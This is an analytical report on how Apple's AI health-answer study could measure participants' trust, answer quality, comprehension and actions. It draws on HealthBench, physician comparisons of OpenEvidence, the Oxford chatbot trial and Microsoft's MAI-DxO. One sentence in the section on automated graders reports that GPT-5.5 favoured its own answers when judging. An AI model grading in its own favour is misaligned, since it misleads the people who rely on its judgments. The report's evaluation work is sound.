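A participant who knows nothing about cardiology may still recognise *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and every participant owns an iPhone. Seeing the journal's name or Apple's could therefore increase their trust in an answer before they read it. Giving some weight to a respected journal is reasonable, but its editors reviewed the article, not the text an AI system later wrote from it. Apple's reputation for making phones is poor evidence that a medical answer is accurate.

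Apple could test in the app how journal names affect trust. For each answer, it could randomly show some participants the journal's name and others a numbered link to the same article. Comparing answers that cite famous journals with answers that cite obscure ones would be less useful, because the questions would differ too. For example, an answer about a heart drug is more likely to cite a famous journal than one about stretching, and people may trust the two answers differently for other reasons.

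Apple would then have to compare right and wrong answers separately. Suppose the journal names raised trust in both by 10 percentage points. Among the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, people would trust another 90 right answers and another 10 wrong ones. The overall trust score would rise from, say, 75% to 85%, but participants would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether the change did more good than harm would depend on how dangerous those 10 errors were.

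The effect of Apple's name on trust is harder to test, since everyone in the study has knowingly downloaded an Apple app. Researchers could instead recruit people outside the study and show them identical answers under Apple's name, an unfamiliar company's name or no name. They could include deliberately wrong answers and correct them at the end. Planting errors in the study app would be unethical because people ask it about their own health, so a test there would have to rely on the system's own mistakes that reviewers later find. Apple's announcement mentions neither comparison.

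## How the quality of the answers can be judged

To find out whether people trust the right answers, researchers must first decide which answers are right. Apple lists the quality of responses among its research questions but has published no method for scoring it. Apple concedes two faults in such tools, that their answers can be incomplete or unclear. An answer can have either fault without containing a false statement, and a clear, thorough answer can still be wrong.

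### Six parts of quality

Quality has at least six parts, and nobody is well placed to judge all of them.

| Part | Question to settle | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Are the medical statements correct? | Physicians, or an automated grader using criteria that physicians wrote |
| Completeness | Is anything missing that this person needs? | Physicians, or an automated grader with a physician's checklist |
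| Support from the source | Does the cited article back the sentence that cites it? | A trained reader with the full article, or an automated grader that physicians spot-check |
| Safe advice on urgency | Does the answer send people to care soon enough, but not needlessly? | Physicians |
| Relevance | Does the answer fit the question and the person? | The participant for the question, a physician for the medical circumstances |
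| Clarity | Is the answer easy to follow? | The participant, though people can think they have understood when they have not |

A participant's rating cannot establish accuracy, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. For example, someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and the app might say yes. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when combined with some of those tablets, harm the kidneys. But a participant who has taken it before without noticing a problem will probably rate the answer as accurate, because it matches what they already believed.

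Asking people again a month later would not solve this, because most headaches go away whatever advice people get. An app that told everyone with a headache not to worry would get thousands of satisfied reports, even though its advice would seriously harm a few people.

Daniel Nadler, the chief executive of OpenEvidence, has argued that doctors can judge the accuracy of AI systems "because they went to medical school" (quoted in Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). By his reasoning, most participants in Apple's study cannot judge the accuracy of the answers they get, because they did not go to medical school.

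Physicians also disagree with each other, especially about broad questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked physicians which of two AI answers was better and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, source quality and completeness, and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

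Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians labeled whether AI answers contained particular recommendations, such as ordering a certain test, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.78. Higher agreement is the main argument for breaking an answer into small items and scoring each one.

### Scoring with HealthBench

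HealthBench, which OpenAI used to test the model behind ChatGPT Health, works this way. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. It contains 5,000 conversations, some with patients and some with health professionals. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, listing what a good answer should or should not contain. The rubrics have 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

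Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chatbot's answer about a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly. The patient is bleeding into a joint and their blood pressure is falling despite treatment. The chatbot, DR. INFO, was made by the researchers' own company.

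| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | | −3 |

The score is −3 divided by 25, or −0.12. If the same answer had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have earned 17 of the 25 points, or 0.68. The points the physicians assign therefore determine how much a missing warning lowers the score compared with a missing dose.

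Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure instead averages the scores of all the conversations first and adjusts only the average if it falls outside the range from 0 to 1. A harmful answer can then offset some of the credit from good ones. For example, averaging −0.12 and 0.68 gives 0.28, compared with 0.34 if the negative score is first raised to zero.

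OpenAI now reports results on HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as a version of HealthBench with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Its scores are adjusted for answer length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 63.4% for that model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, its newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. Models also lose points for leaving out useful details, so a score of 63.4% does not mean that more than a third of the answers were wrong.

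OpenAI ran these tests itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models. The choice of grader can change a model's score by more than the gaps between leading models. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B to grade an OpenAI model on the original HealthBench, and the model scored 6.9 points higher than when OpenAI had graded it with GPT-4.1. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, the difference was 11.6 points.

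Rubrics also favour long answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' concise, standard and detailed answers to the same questions, and both models' scores rose with length. If Apple shortens OpenEvidence's text for ordinary readers, a rubric written for clinicians could penalise an answer for leaving out details those readers don't need.

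An average score also hides how much answers vary between attempts. When researchers asked a model the same HealthBench question 16 times, the worst answer could score a third below the average, TechRound reports. A participant in Apple's study will usually see only one answer, which may be the worst.

### How OpenEvidence has performed

The medical content in the study app comes from OpenEvidence, and researchers disagree about its quality. Early comparisons were small. In *Battle of the Bots*, a test on bone and joint infections, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot each answered 119 of 126 questions correctly, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 117 correctly.

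The dispute began in June 2026, when Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a larger comparison in *Nature Medicine*. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, against three general-purpose models. The tests included 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 500 items from HealthBench. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores:

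| | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

OpenEvidence scored only three questions below Claude on MedQA, but more than 14 points below it on HealthBench. The team also tested the systems on 100 real questions that NYU physicians had asked an AI model. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three reviewing each answer. They preferred the general-purpose models and rated OpenEvidence about the same as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

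OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's two main objections. OpenEvidence said that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the answers during training. It also said that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann said that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

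The objection about training data is reasonable, and the paper's reviewers raised it too. But it does not explain the result on the 100 NYU questions, which were not public. OpenEvidence complains that the researchers did not make clear how they chose those questions.

Three days after the paper came out, according to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. This was the work by Feng and colleagues, in which 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician saw two unlabelled answers to a question in their own specialty. The researchers subtracted the share of comparisons each system lost from the share it won, and left ties out of both:

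| | Accuracy: wins minus losses, percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. The researchers have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who did not have an account with it. The comparison doesn't measure how often any system was wrong, because the better of two answers may still contain an error.

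Feng and colleagues suggest that the kind of question explains some of the conflict with the NYU results. The questions from OpenEvidence's users were much longer than the NYU physicians' short ones. However, both teams also used questions from HealthBench and reached opposite conclusions. In the NYU test, a panel of three AI models scored the answers and put OpenEvidence well behind. Feng's physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and put it ahead, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The teams tested different versions of some models, but the method of judging probably matters too.

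Wu and colleagues studied how much harm could result if a doctor followed an AI's advice. They used 100 cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists, and asked specialists to rate 4,249 possible actions as appropriate or harmful. An answer could fail by recommending a harmful action or by omitting an important one. In the July 2026 version of the study, general-purpose models made potentially severe errors in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, did so in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the differences among those four were not statistically significant.

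More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Participants are unlikely to notice omissions, since an answer that leaves out a necessary test can be correct in every sentence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often marked advice as missing when an answer had only implied it. They also scored doing nothing, which carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

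OpenEvidence (2026) responded that the benchmark results were not peer reviewed and "should be taken with a grain of salt". It pointed instead to another part of the research, in which physicians could use any tool. They used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI chatbots for 19.8%. These figures are good evidence that doctors like the product, but they do not show that its answers are right.

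A high average can also hide a few very bad answers. In *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026), the developers of a long COVID chatbot had GPT-4o grade its answers and OpenEvidence's on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were almost equal, at 4.31 and 4.27, but three of OpenEvidence's 50 answers received the lowest possible score on at least one measure, while none of the long COVID chatbot's did.

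These researchers tested OpenEvidence's product for clinicians, mostly on clinical questions, and the results may not carry over to Apple's app. *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation* includes the case of a patient who has had a blood clot. The reference answer lists progestin-only pills, the implant and the hormonal coil as suitable. OpenEvidence recommended "nonhormonal or progestin-only contraceptive methods". A gynaecologist can easily turn that into a list of options, but a patient may not know that the implant is one of them.

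General-purpose models can also give dangerous answers to patients' questions. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. A comparable figure for the study app would be more useful than another comparison of tools for doctors.

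### Whether the sources support the answers

An answer may cite an article that does not exist, concerns something else or supports only a weaker claim. To check, a reviewer splits the answer into separate statements, opens the source cited for each and decides whether it supports the statement, contradicts it or does not address it. An AI model can do the same for thousands of answers, with people checking a sample. The reviewer needs to read the article itself, because a working link and a relevant-sounding title are weak evidence that it supports the statement.

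OpenEvidence has done well on simpler checks. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* scored six models' answers about eye surgery on whether the references were real and relevant, and OpenEvidence came first. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), one physician reviewer described its output as "essentially free from hallucinations" (invented facts or references). Neither result shows that each cited article supports the sentence attached to it.

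The larger evaluations have the same gap. Wu and colleagues did not assess citations. Feng and colleagues asked physicians which answer had more authoritative sources, and OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, 38.8 points, on that question. But in that part of the study the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they had to judge the sources from what the text mentioned.

Zhao and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model earned points for matching evidence only if it stated the medical rule that applied to a patient and named a source for it. The average score across ten models was 0.165 out of 1. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, scored highest at 0.344, ahead of OpenEvidence on this measure. The low scores do not mean that most citations were false, because the models often applied evidence correctly without naming it.

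In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade based on the strength of the research it cites. The company says the grade applies to the evidence, not the answer. An answer that cites a large, well-run trial could therefore earn a high grade even if it misreports the trial's findings. In its announcement, Apple does not say whether participants will see these grades.

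A good answer also admits when no adequate source exists. *Confident but unsupported* describes a way to test this with questions about whether drugs can injure the liver. Five models answered three times about each drug from their own knowledge and three times from a supplied set of research abstracts, with instructions to decline if the abstracts did not contain enough direct evidence. Apple's reviewers could apply the same idea to questions on topics such as a new supplement that nobody has studied properly. They should score a confident answer with three loosely related citations lower than a plain statement that nobody knows.

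### Answers based on personal health data

Personal data can make an answer more relevant by narrowing the possibilities. If someone asks why they are always tired, a general answer might list poor sleep, stress, thyroid disease and many other causes. If their lab results show low ferritin, a protein whose level reflects the body's iron stores, the answer can start with iron deficiency and suggest asking a doctor what is causing it.

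The data can also mislead. An Apple Watch estimates fitness from heart rate and movement, while a laboratory measures it with a mask that records how much oxygen a person uses during hard exercise. A medicine that slows the heart can distort the watch's estimate. A night when the watch was on its charger may look like a night without sleep. The records may also lack the diagnosis or prescription that would explain an unusual reading.

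A *Washington Post* reporter ran into these problems in January 2026 after giving chatbots ten years of Apple Watch data. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* reports that when he asked for a grade for his heart health, ChatGPT gave him failing marks, including an F, and Claude gave him about a C. Both chatbots relied heavily on the watch's fitness estimates and presented their grades as meaningful summaries of his long-term health. A physician who reviewed his full medical record found no cause for concern.

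The data came from one man, and asking for a letter grade encourages a chatbot to give a firmer verdict than the data can support. The physician also had information that the chatbots lacked. But participants in Apple's study may ask similar questions, and the app may have no more of their medical history than the chatbots had of the man's.

Zhao and colleagues ran a more systematic test on lab results, giving ten models 365 real reports with little background and without saying what the medical problem was. On average, the models scored 0.770 for picking out the important information but only 0.160 for recommending what to do about it. OpenEvidence had the highest overall score on these reports, 0.447, although it came seventh on cases that stated the question clearly. The materials were in Chinese, and the researchers used OpenEvidence through its website, so its result is not strictly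 comparable with the others. Still, the gap between the two average scores suggests a risk for Apple that an answer will correctly point out an abnormal result but give poor advice about it.

Extra information can do harm even when it is accurate. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each of their 100 cases by changing details, such as past illnesses, that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though the clinical tools declined less. Similarly, in the January test of ChatGPT Health, the crisis banner disappeared when researchers added normal test results. Apple's software could cause the same kind of error if it attaches six months of sleep data to a question about a rash.

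### What Apple would have to do

Apple could start by having physicians score the random sample of answers that it already needs for measuring calibrated trust. That sample would contain few dangerous cases, so Apple would also need to add extra answers about urgent symptoms, then weight each group by its share of all answers. Suppose 2% of all answers concern urgent symptoms, and reviewers find errors in 10% of those and 3% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.1%. If reviewers checked 500 urgent answers and 1,960 others and pooled the results without weighting, they would get about 4.4%.

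Apple should not rely on the app's own guardrail to find urgent questions, because the urgent questions it misses are the most important to review.

Even a careful sample can miss rare failures. If reviewers check 300 answers and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 severe errors in a million answers. Apple would therefore also need to test the system on prepared cases, including emergencies that participants seldom describe, and repeat the tests whenever OpenEvidence changes its model.

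Three physicians should review each answer independently, because physicians' judgments differ, and they should not see the participant's rating. They would need the question, the answer as the participant saw it, any health data the system used and the full text of the cited articles. At five minutes per review, three reviews of each of 2,460 answers would take about 615 hours. That is modest for a study of up to 200,000 people, though checking every citation properly would take longer.

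Automated graders could cover many more answers, but they need specific criteria. With detailed rubrics, the grader that Wu and colleagues built agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. When Feng and colleagues simply asked AI models which answer was better, the models usually picked the same winner as the physicians but ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. Apple would have to pay physicians to write criteria for the kinds of questions its participants ask. It would also have to use a grader from a different developer than the model that wrote the answers.

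To test whether HealthKit data improves the answers, Apple could have the system write two answers to the same question, one with the participant's data and one without, and show the participant one of them at random. Physicians could compare the two answers without knowing which one used the data. Comparing people who share data with people who do not would mix up the effect of the data with other differences between the two groups.

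Apple should report each part of quality separately, since a single score could rise because the answers became clearer even as the advice on urgency got worse. It should also describe the mix of questions, because a low error rate would mean little if most people asked about step counts. Rajkomar (2026), who works at Apple, has called for standard descriptions of the questions in health AI tests, much as clinical trials describe their participants.

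Outside researchers would need access to the system to check the results, and OpenEvidence has so far been selective about granting it. Nadler told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal" in advising researchers on how to run their tests.

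## Do people understand the answers and act well on them?

A correct answer helps only if the reader understands it and acts sensibly on it. Apple wants to study comprehension, "everyday health actions" and whether AI can help people prepare for appointments. The measures it has disclosed match these aims only loosely. Participants rate and comment on answers, complete surveys and, if they choose, share HealthKit data. ABC News describes the surveys as a way for people to share their experiences. Apple mentions no test of whether participants understood an answer.

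### The Oxford trial

A trial cited in ABC News' report on the study shows that a chatbot's medical knowledge doesn't ensure that people who use it make good decisions. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Working with doctors, they wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother feels constantly exhausted and out of breath.

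*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 people, recruited online and selected to match the demographics of UK adults. Most had no medical training. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience.

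Participants had to say what condition the person in a scenario might have and what the person should do, such as treat it at home, see a family doctor or call an ambulance. The journal's press notice, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), says each participant received all ten scenarios, while heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* says each received one.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the chatbots. The table combines the press notice's figures with heise's figures for the control group.

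| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at identifying the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. Mahdi told Science News that the difference in identifying conditions was statistically meaningful (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

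Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety than identifying the condition, although news reports usually lead with the fall from 95% to 35% in conditions identified. Someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for meningitis and calls an ambulance has still done the right thing. The chatbots alone recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so better communication would not have been enough to make their advice safe.

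### Where the conversations failed

According to heise, the chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of their conversations with participants. The fall from 94.9% can therefore be split roughly in two. Between 22 and 30 percentage points came from conversations in which the chatbot never named a relevant condition, and at least another 30 came from conversations in which it named one but the participant did not adopt it.

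*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, attributes about half of the mistakes to users who gave too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms. That share is probably a rough estimate, because the researchers read only about 30 conversations closely. In one gallstones scenario, a participant described "severe stomach pains" that had lasted an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

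Two other participants had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage, and both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. The other called it a "terrible headache" and did not mention how it began, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

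The second participant left out an important clue, but the chatbot's answer was poor even for the symptoms the participant did report. A headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis, which is also an emergency. Bean argues that users should not have to write the perfect question and that chatbots should ask for missing details, as doctors do. In this case, it might have been enough for the chatbot to ask whether the headache had started suddenly.

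The second loss is closer to what Apple means by comprehension. Bean and colleagues report that the chatbots often mixed good and bad recommendations, and that users struggled to tell them apart. A chatbot that lists migraine, tension headache and brain haemorrhage has named the right condition, but the reader still has to choose between them. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some people misunderstood or ignored the advice.

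The trial's main scores count misunderstanding the chatbot's advice and ignoring it as the same failure, although they are different problems. For example, if the chatbot says a haemorrhage is the most likely cause, one reader might think it said migraine, while another might understand the answer but trust it too little and prefer their own theory.

ABC News links the chatbot users' low scores to the difficulty of understanding "dense guidance". Apple's plain-language answers would help with that difficulty, but simpler wording cannot make up for a symptom the user never mentioned or remove bad advice from an answer that also contains good advice.

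Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the chatbots' high scores when tested alone were somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written those queries. This is a fair criticism of the 94.9% figure, which measures how well the models did when given a complete and orderly description. It does not affect the comparison between the chatbot users and the control group, because both groups were ordinary people.

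### Do the results apply to Apple's study?

The Oxford participants were dealing with invented illnesses. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, told The Star's source that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. They may take more care, and they can check whether a pain gets worse when they move. But the Oxford participants had a written description that contained the important symptoms, while a person with a real illness has to notice the symptoms and work out which ones matter.

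The health system also affects what people do. A British participant deciding whether an imaginary patient should see a family doctor did not have to think about a bill. Someone in Apple's study may understand that they need an appointment but put it off because of the cost.

The chatbots in the trial date from 2024. OpenAI has since retired the model the researchers tested, and says its newer models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. It also says ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version did. These figures come from the company's own data and measure the chatbot's behaviour, not the decisions people make after using it.

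Mahdi argues that the models already had so much medical knowledge in late 2024 that more would help little. This is convincing for identifying conditions, where they scored 94.9% on their own, but much less so for choosing a course of action, where newer models could well do better. The triage tests that Ramaswamy's and Fraile Navarro's teams ran in 2026 cannot settle this, because researchers wrote the messages and no real patients took part. Mahdi's team plans further studies in other languages and over time, which could show whether newer models have narrowed the gap for real users.

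Unlike the Oxford chatbots, Apple's app bases its answers on medical literature. This should reduce invented facts, but a search on stomach pain can still return excellent articles about indigestion when the person has gallstones. Shared health data could fill some gaps, such as a recent blood test, but it wouldn't show where someone's stomach hurts. Apple has not said whether the app asks participants for missing details. If it doesn't, the Oxford problem of people leaving out important details may remain, even if the answers are easy to read.

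### Diagnosis without a patient in the conversation

Microsoft's research shows how well an AI system can diagnose when it asks the questions and always gets a clear reply. The system, called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely conditions, while another looks for evidence against the top condition. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

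The cases include 304 difficult ones from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The system first receives two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and is struggling to get enough oxygen. A second AI model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe this set-up in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the research.

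Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026, along with a second set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the shares of correct diagnoses:

| | Difficult journal cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with reference materials, 22% without | 47% |

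MAI-DxO started with much less information than the Oxford researchers gave their chatbots in the tests without participants. It did well because it could obtain the missing information, which supports Bean's argument for follow-up questions.

But the gatekeeper is an unusually good source of information. It replies in clinical language and refuses requests that are too vague. If the case file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents one consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged only eight as potentially problematic. A real patient who is asked whether the pain spreads to their back may be unsure, forget that it did last week or change the subject.

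The gatekeeper also never has to understand the diagnosis or decide what to do about it, so MAI-DxO's score is little help with the second half of the Oxford problem, where people had the right condition on their screens and did not use it. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and the simulation did not measure whether patients would have recovered better.

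Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. The comparison should show how much accuracy the system loses when real people answer its questions. The company has not given a start date.

### How to test comprehension

Suppose a participant asks about a sore throat. The app replies that most sore throats clear up within a week, and that the participant should see a doctor if theirs does not and get emergency help if they have trouble breathing or cannot swallow liquids.

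Researchers can ask participants to restate the advice in their own words, a method doctors and nurses use with patients and call teach-back. Someone who writes "it's a virus, so wait a week" has remembered the reassurance but not the warning that came with it. However, typing a summary on a phone takes effort, and some people understand advice better than they can write it down.

A quicker test is to ask people what they should do next in a particular situation. The app could ask, "It is day three and you can't swallow water. According to the answer, what should you do?" and offer four choices. Some people will guess correctly, so researchers need to adjust the result. If 70% choose the right option, and everyone who does not know picks one of the four at random, the share who know is (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%.

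Either test should compare the participant's response with what the answer said, even when the answer was medically wrong. Someone who accurately repeats bad advice has understood it, and may be in more danger than someone who misread it. Researchers therefore need to combine comprehension scores with physicians' judgments of the same answers, because higher scores could otherwise mean that more people are following bad advice.

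Surveys can also ask people whether they understood an answer or feel better informed. This is much easier but gives weaker evidence, because people who missed a warning do not know they missed it and may honestly report that the answer was clear. If 90% of participants said they understood an answer but only 60% could identify the next step, the 30-point difference would be more useful to Apple than either figure alone.

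Answers that use personal data require separate questions. For example, the app might show a participant that their resting heart rate is 58 and that the usual adult range is 60 to 100. A fit person may conclude that something is wrong, although a rate slightly below 60 is common in people who exercise a lot. Apple says it wants to explore how personal data affects understanding, but a relevance rating would not reveal this mistake, because a worried participant might find the answer extremely relevant.

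Because the app reportedly asks about education, Apple can also check whether people with less schooling understand its plain-language answers. Average understanding across all participants could be high even if those people understood very little.

### How to tell what people did

Asking people is the simplest way to learn whether they changed their diet, bought a medicine or called a doctor, and for many such actions it is the only way. But people forget, and they tend to report what they think they should have done. If the study's surveys are monthly, as Technopolis News reports, a participant may have to remember what they did about a rash three weeks earlier. A short question a few days after an answer would be more reliable, especially if it mentioned the topic and was about what the person did rather than whether the answer helped.

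HealthKit data on things a phone or watch can measure, such as walking and sleep, does not rely on people's memory, but it is easy to misread. People are most likely to ask about their resting heart rate when it is unusually high. Suppose someone whose rate normally varies around 65 beats per minute notices a reading of 73 after a bad week, asks the app about it, and is back at 65 two weeks later. The rate would probably have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and without a comparison group it can make useless advice look effective.

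Doctor visits are harder to count than steps. A new lab result in a participant's shared records suggests that they saw a clinician, but many visits produce no lab result, and a decision not to see a clinician leaves no record.

To judge whether people acted well on the answers, physicians would have to review a sample of questions and decide how soon each person needed care. Researchers could then compare that judgment with what the person did. Even a complete count of visits would not be enough, because if 50 people who needed a doctor stayed at home and 50 who did not need one made an appointment, the total would be the same as if all 100 had made the right choice. Researchers would also need to ask participants why they acted as they did, since someone who stayed at home may have misunderstood the answer, disbelieved it or been unable to get an appointment.

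The Oxford trial measured choices about imaginary patients, so it could not follow people to see what they did. Apple's study can, which is one of its advantages. Using the surveys mainly to ask whether people liked the app would waste that advantage.

### Preparing for a doctor's appointment

Apple's Sumbul Desai hopes that patients will feel "more prepared, informed, and confident" at appointments, but researchers can measure that feeling more easily than they can measure how well prepared patients are. A well-prepared patient might bring an accurate account of their symptoms, a list of their medicines and the two or three questions that matter most to them.

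Kinnersley and colleagues' Cochrane review *Interventions before consultations for helping patients address their information needs* (2007) combined 33 randomised trials of ways to help patients prepare, with 8,244 patients in total. Most of the trials tested question checklists or coaching. Patients who received this help asked somewhat more questions and were very slightly more satisfied, but the review found no clear improvement in their knowledge. The trials are old and did not involve AI, but they suggest that Apple should compare its app with a simple checklist, which costs almost nothing and needs no health data.

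Unlike a sheet of paper, AI can explain an unfamiliar term in a lab report or turn months of sleep data into a short summary. Using AI to prepare for a doctor's visit may also be safer than using it to decide whether to go, because the doctor can ask about a symptom the patient left out. In the gallstones conversation, a doctor would probably have asked where the pain was.

Patients may arrive with the wrong explanation and describe only the symptoms that fit it. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that they have indigestion, they may talk about what they ate and forget to mention that the pain wakes them at night. ICT&health notes that researchers don't yet know enough about whether consulting AI first improves patients' understanding or adds uncertainty.

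To find out, Apple could ask participants with upcoming appointments to list their main concerns, then randomly give some of them the AI's help and others a standard checklist. Afterwards, both groups would report whether they had raised those concerns, what the doctor advised and what they planned to do. Participants who share their health records might also let researchers compare their reports with the doctor's written summary, which would show whether the preparation helped them understand the doctor, not just the app.

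## What 200,000 volunteers can and cannot show

The Oxford trial had 1,298 participants. Apple will accept up to 200,000, enough to measure small differences and to study groups that a smaller trial would barely include. But a larger sample reduces only random error. It does not correct for bias in who joins or who keeps answering, or show what would have happened without the app.

### What the sample size buys

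If 200,000 people were a random sample of a larger population and half of them answered yes to a yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. With 2,000 replies, it would be about 2.2 points. Apple would be unlikely to design a health app differently because trust was 52% instead of 50%, so 2,000 replies would be nearly as useful for estimating an overall average.

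The extra people matter more for small groups. Apple's earlier research gives an idea of how many to expect. The Apple Heart & Movement Study, which began in 2019, collects activity and heart data from people with iPhones and Apple Watches. Truslow, Spillane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding activity and physiology at scale*, describe 82,809 of its early participants. The table shows how many people from some small groups would join the AI study if it filled up with the same mix:

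| Group | Heart & Movement Study | Expected among 200,000 | Margin on a 50% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 853 | 2,060 | 2.2 points |
| Heart failure | 478 | 1,150 | 2.9 points |
| Liver disease | 255 | 620 | 3.9 points |
| Pregnant | 145 | 350 | 5.2 points |

A trial the size of Oxford's, with the same mix, would include about seven people with heart failure and two who were pregnant.

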